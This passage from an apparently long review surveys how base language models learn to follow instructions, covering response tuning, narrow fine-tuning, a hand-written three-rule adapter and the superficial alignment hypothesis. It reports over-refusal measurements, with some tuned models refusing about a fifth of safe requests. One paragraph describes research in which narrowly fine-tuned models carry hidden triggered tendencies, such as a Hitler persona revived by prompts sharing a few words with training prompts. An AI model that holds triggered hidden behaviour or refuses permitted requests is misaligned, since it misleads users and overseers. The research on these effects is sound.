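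| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 2% / 1% | 13% / 3% | 13% / 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 5% / 1% | 16% / 3% | 8% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 5% / 1% | 11% / 4% | 5% / 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 13% / 8% | 18% / 7% | 17% / 14% |

Training on responses alone was enough to make at least four out of five answers acceptable for every model and dataset. This is more direct evidence of instruction following than a win rate, because the students judged each response against its instruction and not only against a competing response.

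The comparison probably exaggerates the gap with the untuned models, though. The rating guidelines required the students to reject responses with repeated statements or unrelated content, so a base model that answered a question properly and then continued into another question would have failed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to stop, which any set of complete responses can teach.

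GPT-4 preferred the response-tuned Gemma models to their instruction-tuned counterparts 37.6% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 40.0% at 9 billion, averaged over the three datasets. An and colleagues infer that larger models with more pretraining are better at processing instructions. The 9-billion model was also pretrained on four times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

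The students' ratings give less support to this inference. After response tuning, the average share of unacceptable answers was 16% for the smaller model and about 10% for the larger one. After instruction tuning, the shares were about 10% and 3%. The larger model did better with either kind of training, and leaving out the instructions raised the share of unacceptable answers by six or seven percentage points for both models.

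### Refusals learned from responses alone

Refusals are a harder case because the model has to judge the request before choosing the right kind of response. An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses. A typical refusal consists of an apology and an explanation that the request is illegal or harmful. Some refusals mention the offense, such as violence toward animals, but because the instructions were removed, the training data contain no examples of requests that should be refused. The table shows how often the models refused unsafe requests, averaged over the three datasets.

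| Base model | Responses only, no added refusals | Responses only, 500 refusals | Pairs, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27% | 49% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21% | 43% | 82% |

A model could get a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so An and colleagues also tested models on safe requests worded much like unsafe ones. Gemma-2-9B, trained on LIMA responses and 500 refusals, refused 79% of the unsafe requests in this test and 20% of the safe ones. It therefore usually distinguished the two, even though no training example contained the difference between them.

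For two of the models, though, the missing instructions mattered far more for refusals than for ordinary requests. Adding 500 refusals to the LIMA responses used to train Gemma-2-2B raised its refusal rate only from 24% to 25%. Pretraining text contains many recipes under the names of dishes, but probably much less about which requests an assistant should refuse. That depends partly on policy, which differs between developers.

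An and colleagues also tried the same idea without any training. They removed the questions from a version of URIAL, the prompt described in the previous section, and kept its four answers, one of them a refusal. GPT-4 rated the responses of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about the same as with the full prompt, on both ordinary and unsafe requests. The shortened prompt still explained that users write their queries under one heading and the assistant answers under another, so it kept some information about how requests and answers go together. However, Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's written rules made no clear difference.

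### What the missing instructions would have taught

Response tuning came close to instruction tuning but nearly always fell short. A loss of knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods' average scores never differed by more than 2.2 points, and response tuning had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons.

The difference is easier to see in how closely the models keep to a request. An and colleagues used InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements. After training on Alpaca, the models met these shares of them:

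| Base model | Untuned | Responses only | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

Training on responses alone brought 80% to 90% of the gain. A response-tuned model that just wrote something answer-like on the topic of the request would meet some requirements by luck, but it would be surprising if it met 60% to 74% of them that way.

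One instruction was to write five questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, with semicolons between the keywords. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions and put keywords in brackets, but it placed them before the questions and separated them with commas. The instruction-tuned model got both details right. In another case, the instruction-tuned model gave a numbered list of interview topics, while the response-tuned model listed them in a sentence.

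Training on answers alone would be expected to produce such errors. The LIMA responses taken from wikiHow average 1,811 tokens, and those from the collection of language tasks average 92. A response-tuned model sees long and short answers, lists and paragraphs, but its training data doesn't show which kinds of request call for each, so it has to rely on whatever it learned in pretraining. The errors may also arise partly because the user's turn is always empty during training, which makes any test instruction unfamiliar input. None of these experiments separates the two causes.

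A study of a different ability also suggests that tuning changes how a model expresses what it can do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on keeping track of things in a story. Tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 points when the models answered open-ended questions. On an implicit test of the same ability, tuning did not improve scores, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

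Base models may differ in how much instruction following is latent. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that shifting internal activations in a particular direction to make base models produce analogies had almost no effect on the output of Gemma-2-9B but partly worked in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the difference to how much instruction data each model saw in pretraining. Yet the two models did about equally well after response tuning, so a failed attempt to steer a base model doesn't mean that a little training will fail too. If instruction data in pretraining did supply the link between instructions and responses, response tuning would only be reviving earlier instruction tuning. The OLMo-7B-Feb2024 result is the best evidence against that, since the model's developers did not intentionally include such data.

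## Training on poems, recipes or chess, and three hand-written rules

Response tuning still shows a model a wide range of good answers. To test whether even that is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on outputs that would be wrong for almost any request, such as poems, and then gave them ordinary instructions. For the most part, the models neither wrote poems regardless of the request nor produced generally poor text, though such training might be expected to cause one or the other.

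### Five narrow datasets

Hewitt and colleagues used five datasets and trained a separate set of models on each:

| Dataset | Examples | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python (MBPP) | 374 | A short request for a piece of code | The code |
| Mathematics (GSM) | 1,000 | A grade-school word problem | A worked solution ending in a number |
| Poems | 571 | "Write a poem called X" | The poem |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for X" | A hyphenated list of ingredients, then the steps |
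| Chess | 1,000 | The ratings of two players | The moves of a game between them |

Hewitt and colleagues used the same method as in instruction tuning. They trained on each dataset five times and compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval with versions of the same base model tuned on LIMA's varied requests. The table gives the average win rates, which had standard deviations of at most 1.1 percentage points across runs.

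| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess at least doubled the base model's win rate, and mathematics raised it most for both models. Each model competed against a tuned version of itself, so the two columns are not directly comparable. OLMo's 30.3% doesn't mean that it gave better answers than Llama did with 23.7%.

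The poem-trained Llama's 23% win rate could mean that it did not answer about half of the requests, or that it answered nearly all of them but usually less well than its opponent.

### Prose from a model trained on poems

The outputs help decide between these possibilities. Hewitt and colleagues show how a model trained on each dataset answered "How did US states get their names?" The model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose, saying the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on mathematics grouped the states by the origin of their names and did no arithmetic. The model trained on Python listed the states one by one with an origin for each name, and wrote no code.

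The recipe model's answer began with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data does, followed by a person's name and a Twitter account. The rest was a hyphenated list of states, which correctly traced Delaware's name to Lord De La Warr. The chess model responded with a chess game.

Some of the answers contain plain errors. The mathematics model listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and traced Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent. Such errors lower a win rate, but they are failures of knowledge. The model still gave an explanation of state names, which was the correct kind of response to the question.

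A model trained only on poems doesn't always write poems. Its training data are equally consistent with writing a poem after any input and with writing whatever the input asks for. The data contain no questions about states, so training doesn't penalize answering one in prose. If the base model already links "Write a poem called X" with poems, as the ranking test in the previous section suggests, a general push toward answering would make the training poems much more probable. Learning to write what the input asks for might then require a smaller change to the model than learning to always write poems. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

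### The chess exception

Hewitt and colleagues report that almost everything the chess model wrote was a chess game. They guess this is partly because games begin in few ways, very often with the move "1. e4". A model can lower its training loss by making those first tokens nearly certain after any input. Once it has written "1. e4", the only sensible continuation is more chess. Poems open with many different words, so training favors no single opening as strongly, and the model has to use the title to predict the first words.

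The recipes suggest that a predictable first token traps a model in its training task only if nothing else can follow that token. Recipes also have a predictable first token, the hyphen, and the recipe model did begin its response to the question about states with one. But a hyphen can begin a list of anything, so the model could still go on to answer the question.

Hewitt and colleagues did not test their guess. One test would be to start every training game at a later move, so that the openings vary, and see whether the win rate rises. Another would be to make the chess-trained model begin its reply with an ordinary word. If it then answered the question, the first few tokens would be the main problem, and the model would still be able to follow instructions after the training.

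The chess exception could also have other explanations. Of the five datasets, only chess has a pair of ratings as input instead of an English phrase or question, and only chess has output that contains no words. With one exception among five datasets, we can't tell which of these differences matters.

### Where the training style persists

Hewitt and colleagues also examined when a narrowly trained model keeps the style of its training data. They gave a model trained on the mathematics problems the instructions from LIMA, and measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two texts count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For each instruction, the researchers plotted two quantities:

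- the similarity of the instruction to the mathematics problems
- the similarity of the model's response to the mathematics solutions, minus its similarity to LIMA's responses

When an instruction closely resembled a math problem, the response had the style of the training solutions, including their notation, which repeats each calculation between double angle brackets. For most other instructions, the response looked normal except that it usually ended with four hash signs and a whole number. The model had learned this ending from the training solutions, which mark their final answers this way, and added it even to text with no number to report.

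The similarity scores alone are weak evidence, because any competent model will respond more mathematically to a more mathematical question. The notation is more convincing, since a model without this training would have little reason to use it. But Hewitt and colleagues describe the pattern from examples and did this analysis only for the mathematics data.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar division in models fine-tuned on narrow sets of harmful examples. Such a model lowers its training loss partly by changing its behavior everywhere and partly by learning tendencies tied to features of the training prompts, such as a code template. In the mathematics model, the closing hash signs would be the first kind of change and the bracketed calculations the second. But a prompt can bring back a trained tendency without being similar in meaning to the training prompts, so a measure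 of similarity in meaning could miss such triggers. In one experiment, a Hitler persona returned when the prompt shared only a few words with one used in training, and even when the prompt included an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

The style of the training data can also spread much further than it did here. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three instruction-tuned models that were fine-tuned on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. On the prompts of IFEval, a test of precise instructions, their median response shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and ignored the lowercase requirement. The terse style may have spread so widely because ordinary questions resemble a user's other requests much more than "Write a poem called X" does. However, these models were also already assistants before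 this fine-tuning, unlike those of Hewitt and colleagues.

### Three rules in place of training

If poems, recipes and arithmetic can all turn a base model into a rough assistant, perhaps the necessary change is simple enough for many kinds of training to produce it by accident. Hewitt and colleagues tested this idea by writing such a change by hand. They left the parameters of Llama-2-7B as they were and combined its probabilities with those of a second, very crude language model made of three rules. If w is a possible next token and x is all the text so far,

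p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Multiplying means that a token needs support from both models. If the program took the average instead, a token that either model strongly favored would remain likely.

The rules give each token a score r(w, x), which is zero for most tokens, and p_rules is proportional to e raised to that score. The program therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by e^r and rescales the results.

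The first rule makes the model more likely to stop as its response gets longer. It gives the end-of-text token a score of 15n/250 after n tokens of response. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to other tokens. In a blog post on the work, Hewitt and colleagues explain that base models otherwise "go on and on".

The second rule gives 15 tokens a fixed score, regardless of the text so far. The left angle bracket gets −4 because it opens the chat template's markers, which base models tend to repeat. "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, since base models often use them in needless refusals or in phrases like "I don't know". Exclamation marks, line breaks and the symbols for lists and headings get +1, which makes them 2.7 times as likely.

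The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used, which cuts the token's relative probability to less than a quarter of what it was. Without this rule, base models often wrote one reasonable sentence and then several variations on it. In the published code, the rule also applies to the words of the instruction.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules work together. Suppose the model is 25 tokens into a tiramisu recipe, has already used the word "Mix", and has only four possible next tokens.

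| Next token | Base model | Score | Multiplied by | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 50% | −5 | 0.0067 | 1.1% |
| "Mix" | 30% | −1.5 | 0.223 | 21.9% |
| "Chill" | 19% | 0 | 1 | 62.3% |
| End of text | 1% | +1.5 | 4.48 | 14.7% |

With greedy decoding, the base model would write "I" and perhaps begin a first-person aside about cooking. With the rules, it writes "Chill" and continues the recipe. If the base model gave the same four probabilities after 100 tokens, the rules would give the end-of-text token a score of 6 and a final probability of 94%, so the recipe would end there.

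None of the rules contains any information about tiramisu or about which answer suits which request, so any match between request and answer must come from the base model. The adapter is a cleaner test of this than training on poems, because it changes no parameters and uses no examples of requests paired with answers.

### What each rule contributes

Llama-2-7B with all three rules won 24.4% of comparisons with its LIMA-tuned version, about as many as after training on mathematics. The researchers also removed one rule at a time:

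| Rules in use | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% ± 0.14 |
| All three | 24.4% ± 0.40 |
| All but the rule for stopping | 10.4% ± 0.30 |
| All but the penalty on used words | 14.3% ± 0.58 |
| All but the 15 fixed scores | 16.3% ± 0.25 |

Removing any one of the three rules while keeping the other two worsens the results, and removing the stopping rule worsens them most. The stopping rule would help a base model that answers the question and then continues into something else, without making it any better at understanding requests. Removing one rule at a time doesn't show how well any single rule would work alone.

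The sample responses vary in quality. The model explained kickball well for someone who has never played it, by comparing it to baseball. When asked how the states got their names, it described the country's size, population and early settlers, at least in the part shown. It answered a request for actors who started on Broadway by introducing a list of actors, but then listed shows and films. Hewitt and colleagues say that only the kickball response is really good, but that they did not select the examples and that many others are more reasonable. The responses about states and Broadway stay on the subject without doing what the user asked, which suggests that the rules are better at keeping the model on topic than at making it carry out the request.

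Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, later used training to choose such scores automatically. They learn one fixed score for every token and add it at every step, as in the second rule. They prove that fixed scores can match the best possible adjustment if the ideal change to each token is the same everywhere in the text, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The rules for stopping and for used words don't meet this condition, because their scores depend on the text so far. The learned scores improved results in mathematics and reasoning, but the models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already followed instructions. The work therefore supports the idea that simple changes can improve a model's answers, but doesn't show that they can make a base model answer.

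### How accidental the results were

Some of the narrow training data consist of instructions, such as "Write a poem called X" or a description of a Python function to write. A model trained on hundreds of fulfilled requests might learn from them to follow instructions. The recipe results are partial evidence against this, because "Recipe for X" is only a title, yet OLMo did almost as well after training on recipes as on poems. Response tuning is better evidence, since it works with no instructions at all. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) likewise reports that LLaMA and Mistral base models became able to follow instructions after training on data that was not made up of instructions. It also reports that hidden instructions in the data did not account for the result, but does not establish what did.

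Hewitt and colleagues tried 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 passes through each dataset and kept the setting that did best on a validation set of general requests. A developer who wanted a poetry generator would choose the setting that gave the best poems, and might train for longer. The win rates therefore show what narrow training can do when the length of training is chosen for general instruction following. A model chosen for its poems might score lower, and the experiment didn't measure by how much.

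The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on the same validation set, which is separate from the AlpacaEval test and has 56 instructions, some written by the researchers and some by GPT-4. The win rate of 24.4% therefore doesn't come from fitting the rules to the test questions. But people who had seen how base models fail picked the 15 tokens and their scores, so the adapter doesn't show that an arbitrary simple change would work. Hewitt and colleagues call it a "constructive proof" only that a simple change exists, and answer "Probably not" to the question of whether narrow training teaches models the same rules. They also tested the adapter only on Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data may have included instructions, while they tested the narrow datasets on OLMo as well.

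A win rate of 24% is far below the 50% expected against an equal opponent, and just over half the 43% that response tuning achieved. Training on a broad range of good answers evidently teaches a model much that poems and hand-written rules don't. Still, even the weakest pair of rules raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 10.4%.

### Narrow training on other base models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, tried narrow training on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned twelve base models, including OLMo-7B, on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. Some datasets were general, and others covered only code, mathematics or older language tasks from the FLAN collection. They then tested ten of the models on twelve benchmarks, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

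One of the code datasets improved a wider range of results than the mathematics datasets did. The FLAN data lowered scores on most benchmarks, even though every FLAN example is an instruction with a correct answer. So training data in the form of instructions isn't enough to improve scores, and narrow-purpose data can help more than data with many kinds of task. The effects also varied considerably between base models.

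How closely the training data matched a benchmark in subject hardly predicted how much a model improved, with a correlation of 0.11. The probability that the base model assigned to the training text was a better predictor, and more probable text brought larger gains. This may be relevant to the poems, which are famous enough that Hewitt and colleagues suspect the base models had memorized some of them. Training a model on text it has already learned may change little except how readily it produces an answer.

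Harada and colleagues also mapped their models in two dimensions, based on the probabilities each gave to a sample of test questions. They followed three base models through ten passes of training, and the paths moved toward a common region whatever the dataset. They interpret this as a shared direction of instruction following, which would fit the idea that many kinds of training produce the same simple change. The map is only suggestive, though, because reducing so much data to two dimensions can distort distances, and a model's position depended mainly on which base model it came from.

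Narrow training can make a newer base model worse at following instructions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Before training, the model already followed many precise instructions, scoring 69.2% on IFEval. After supervised training on worked solutions from a larger model, its score fell to 42.3% or 41.4%, depending on whether the larger model had written the solutions in its "thinking" mode.

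This is consistent with the earlier gains from mathematics training. Llama-2-7B rarely gave a usable answer before training, so almost any training that encouraged it to answer helped, while Qwen3-14B-Base had little to gain from such training and more to lose. The benchmarks also measure different things. A model could explain the names of the states well enough to win a comparison on AlpacaEval and still fail IFEval by ignoring a word limit.

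The narrow subject itself did not cause the loss. When Huan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, its IFEval score was 70.0%. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, changed the model's token probabilities much less than supervised training on another model's solutions did. In mathematical text, it mainly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while supervised training also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

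## How much must be added to a pretrained model

A prompt, training on a thousand answers, or three hand-written rules can each turn a base model into some kind of assistant. The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues would explain why such small additions are enough. They hypothesize that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later tuning, or alignment, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they add, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

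Researchers have offered three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. The first is that tuning needs little data. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens, while developers now pretrain models on trillions. The second is that few parameters have to change. A common method called LoRA leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains an adapter with less than 1% as many. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. The third is that prompting alone can get a pretrained model to follow instructions, as with URIAL.

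### Tasks that keep improving with more tuning

If a few examples were all a model needed, its scores should soon stop rising as the training set grows. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples and found no such plateau. The score P roughly followed a power law in the number of examples D:

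P = a × D^(1/b)

Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, 10^(1/b). The values below follow from the coefficients fitted for Llama-3-8B.

| Test and training data | Score with 100 examples | Score with 1,000 examples | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval), Conifer data | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Instruction following (IFEval), Dolly data | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |
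| Grade-school mathematics | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Questions that need several steps | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |

Instruction following also improved, though less predictably than mathematics. The Conifer dataset consists of requests with many explicit constraints, like those in IFEval, while the Dolly dataset contains ordinary requests. According to the fitted curves, 100 Conifer examples help more than 1,000 Dolly examples, so the choice of data can matter more than the amount.

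Raghavendra and colleagues also compared training on 1,000 LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems after training on LIMA and 46.5% after training on mathematics. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics version's on 0.24%. Much of the evidence that base models can follow instructions comes from win rates, but a judge may favor a response that sounds like an assistant's even when the answer is wrong.

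GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. One study fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, then asked it questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of the year's most streamed singer. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%, and to 55% in a version first trained to answer such questions step by step.

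These results contradict Raghavendra and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, which is that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples can saturate its performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues made a weaker claim, that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples can tune it "sufficiently". Whether the results also contradict this claim depends on what counts as sufficient.

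Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts part of the hypothesis, arguing that post-training (all the tuning after pretraining) mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers improved the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which then improve its results on many other tests.

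Lambert also expects that as developers put more computing into reinforcement learning, the idea that tuning only brings out existing abilities will describe frontier models less well. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of what pretraining took. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could use 10,000 to 100,000 processor hours.

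One project kept improving a model's mathematics by fine-tuning it on up to 14.3 million examples, which seems to support the critics. In an earlier Interconnects post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems achieves far more.

### The length of the shortest program

Examples, parameters, prompts and processor hours are hard to compare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, February 2026) converts examples, parameters and prompts into a single measure, the length of a computer program in bits.

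They define a task T as a set of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program P may use a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task at performance δ, given the model, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : average score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help, excluding the model's weights. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score without the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ).

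No general procedure can find the shortest program. But any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound, because the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore turned the three kinds of evidence into three ways of writing programs in Python:

- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every input.
- A data program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
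- A parameter program stores the weights of a trained adapter, at 16 bits per parameter.

The length includes the script but not the standard software libraries it calls. The model itself compresses the text. A token with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits, which is the training loss with logarithms to base 2, so text to which the model already gives high probability takes few bits to store.

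Suppose the script takes 3,000 bits and the model needs 2 bits per token on average. URIAL's prompt has 1,011 tokens, LIMA has 750,000, and a hypothetical adapter has 10 million parameters.

| Contents of the program | Bits for the contents | Total with the script | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's prompt | 1,011 × 2 = 2,022 | 5,022 (0.6 kilobytes) | 50% |
| LIMA's examples | 750,000 × 2 = 1,500,000 | 1,503,000 (188 kilobytes) | 65% |
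| An adapter | 10,000,000 × 16 = 160,000,000 | 160,003,000 (20 megabytes) | 60% |

The complexity of the task is then at most 5,022 bits at a score of 50%, and at most 1,503,000 bits at 65%. The adapter does not lower either bound, because the data program is shorter and scores higher. Plotting the best score found for each program length gives a curve, which shorter programs discovered later can raise but not lower.

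In the real experiments, prompts worked best when the fewest bits were added, training examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. With 4,358 added bits (about half a kilobyte), Olmo3 32B scored 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, whereas the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with nothing added. Increasing the addition to about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes) raised Olmo3 32B's score to only 78.4%.

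### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

To see what each stage of training contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared three checkpoints, or saved versions, each of Olmo3 7B and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. For each model, one checkpoint had random weights, one had finished the main stage of pretraining, and one had finished post-training.

They measured instruction following with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow rules. IFEval has no training set, so they had a larger Olmo model answer 15,000 similar requests several times and kept the roughly 37,000 responses that satisfied the rules.

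Olmo3 7B with random weights scored at most 26.6% across the programs tested, while the pretrained checkpoint reached 68.5%. A model that has learned nothing from pretraining can apparently still meet about a quarter of the rules. The base models that Kelly and colleagues pretrained on web pages alone met 28.0% of IFEval's constraints, only slightly above this random-weight baseline, although the two experiments differ in their setup.

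Pretraining therefore made good performance possible, but reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. With 100,000 bits, the pretrained checkpoint scored far below its best. After post-training, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, brought almost no gain.

Mathematics showed the same pattern. Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% with random weights, but after pretraining it reached 67.6% with a program of 5 million bits. SmolLM3 reached 58.4% after pretraining, but only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

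That last figure probably reflects the method of counting more than it reflects SmolLM3. It is roughly the size of a copy of the model, at 16 bits for each of its 3 billion parameters. In principle, a program could store the training data instead and repeat the training run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the full mathematics dataset at 30 million bits, so the true complexity may well be more than a thousand times lower than the bound.

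The contribution of post-training is also hard to isolate. Both developers had already trained the post-trained checkpoints on data for IFEval and the mathematics test. Those checkpoints had also gone through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which the pretrained checkpoints had not. Mid-training used 150 billion tokens for Olmo3 7B and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, and it may account for some of the drop in program length.

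### How an ability can be present and still take a long program

Suppose a base model can write in lowercase, keep to a word limit and avoid commas, because it has seen text of each kind. If it also connects the wording of a rule with the matching behavior, a short prompt telling it to obey every rule may be enough. If that connection is weak, the program has to strengthen it for each kind of rule, even though the model can already produce the behavior. This may take hundreds of examples, which all count toward the program's length.

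Post-training stores such specifications in the weights, so later programs can omit them and be shorter, even though the task is no simpler.

Some of what post-training adds may also be new. On IFEval, SmolLM3 reached at most 49.6% from the pretrained checkpoint and 70.5% from the post-trained one. A program that repeated all the later training would bring the pretrained checkpoint to 70.5%, but the data for post-training alone came to about 150 gigabytes. The experiments don't show whether a program of a few megabytes could do the same.

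### A code model after 5% of the data

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) looked more closely at the early part of tuning. The researchers tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing programs, in two stages, first on 75,000 pairs of instructions and code and then on 110,000 more difficult pairs. They tested versions trained on growing shares of each set.

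| Training so far | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 | BigCodeBench, from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first stage | 81.7% | 78.4% | 12.7% | 36.1% |
| All of the first stage | 78.0% | 77.2% | 14.6% | 35.1% |
| 20% of the second stage | 81.7% | 76.9% | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| All of the second stage | 81.7% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 33.3% |

On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, training on 5% of the first stage's data (about 3,750 examples, which took 20 minutes) did about as well as everything that followed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop to 78.0% is a difference of six problems.

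Chang and colleagues did not run the untuned model on these four tests, because the tests used a chat template. The early scores could reflect an ability the base model would have shown with a suitable prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the first 5% added.

The score on DS-1000, which tests practical data science problems, followed a different course. It hardly rose during the rest of the first stage, then more than doubled within the first fifth of the second, a jump that a smooth power law would not have predicted. The new data must have supplied something the old data lacked, whether a skill or a better fit to the test's unusual format.

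Later tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. The base model had learned to fill gaps in existing code, and its average score on three tests of this skill fell from 66.1% to 64.8% over the first stage's versions and 64.6% over the second's. On tests of completing unfinished code, its score had risen from 35.9% to 59.3% on one by the end, but had fallen from 39.7% to 27.9% on another. The first few thousand examples may mostly bring out what a model can already do, but further tuning changes which tasks it does well.

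### What program length settles, and what it leaves open

Much of the disagreement between Zhou and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues disappears once their claims specify a target score. In the fitted curve for Conifer, going from 100 to 5,000 examples raises the IFEval score from about 46% to 64%. Raghavendra and colleagues are right that this is a large improvement. But if each example has 500 tokens and the model needs one bit per token, all 5,000 examples take up only about 310 kilobytes. Performance can therefore keep rising with more data while the total addition remains tiny compared with the terabytes used in pretraining.

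Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning is harder to settle this way, because program length ignores running time. A program that contains the rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play is short, yet after enough computation it plays very well without any pretrained model. A short program could likewise make a language model practice on problems for thousands of hours, so a short program doesn't prove that the ability was already in the model. To rule out that the ability came from the added computation, one would need to know C(T_δ), the complexity without the model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate. The poor scores of the random checkpoints are indirect evidence that this complexity is high.

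Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching it by measuring how much a model learns from its training data. For each training example, they take the number of bits the model needs to encode the answer before it trains on that example, subtract the average number the finished model needs for a new answer, and add up the differences. Suppose two models each need 8 bits per answer before training and 1 bit after. One gets there after a single example, so its total is 7 bits, which suggests a latent ability. The other improves evenly over 10,000 examples, so its total is about 35,000 bits, which looks more like teaching. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

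Neither measure sets a boundary for what counts as latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for tuning to count as superficial. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes raising the probability of behaviors a model can already reach from expanding the set of behaviors it can reach. This still requires deciding how improbable a behavior may be before it counts as out of reach. Instruction following in the pretrained Olmo3 7B, as measured by IFEval, is latent if an addition of 3 megabytes counts as small, but not if the addition has to fit into a short prompt.

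## Instruction-like text in the pretraining data

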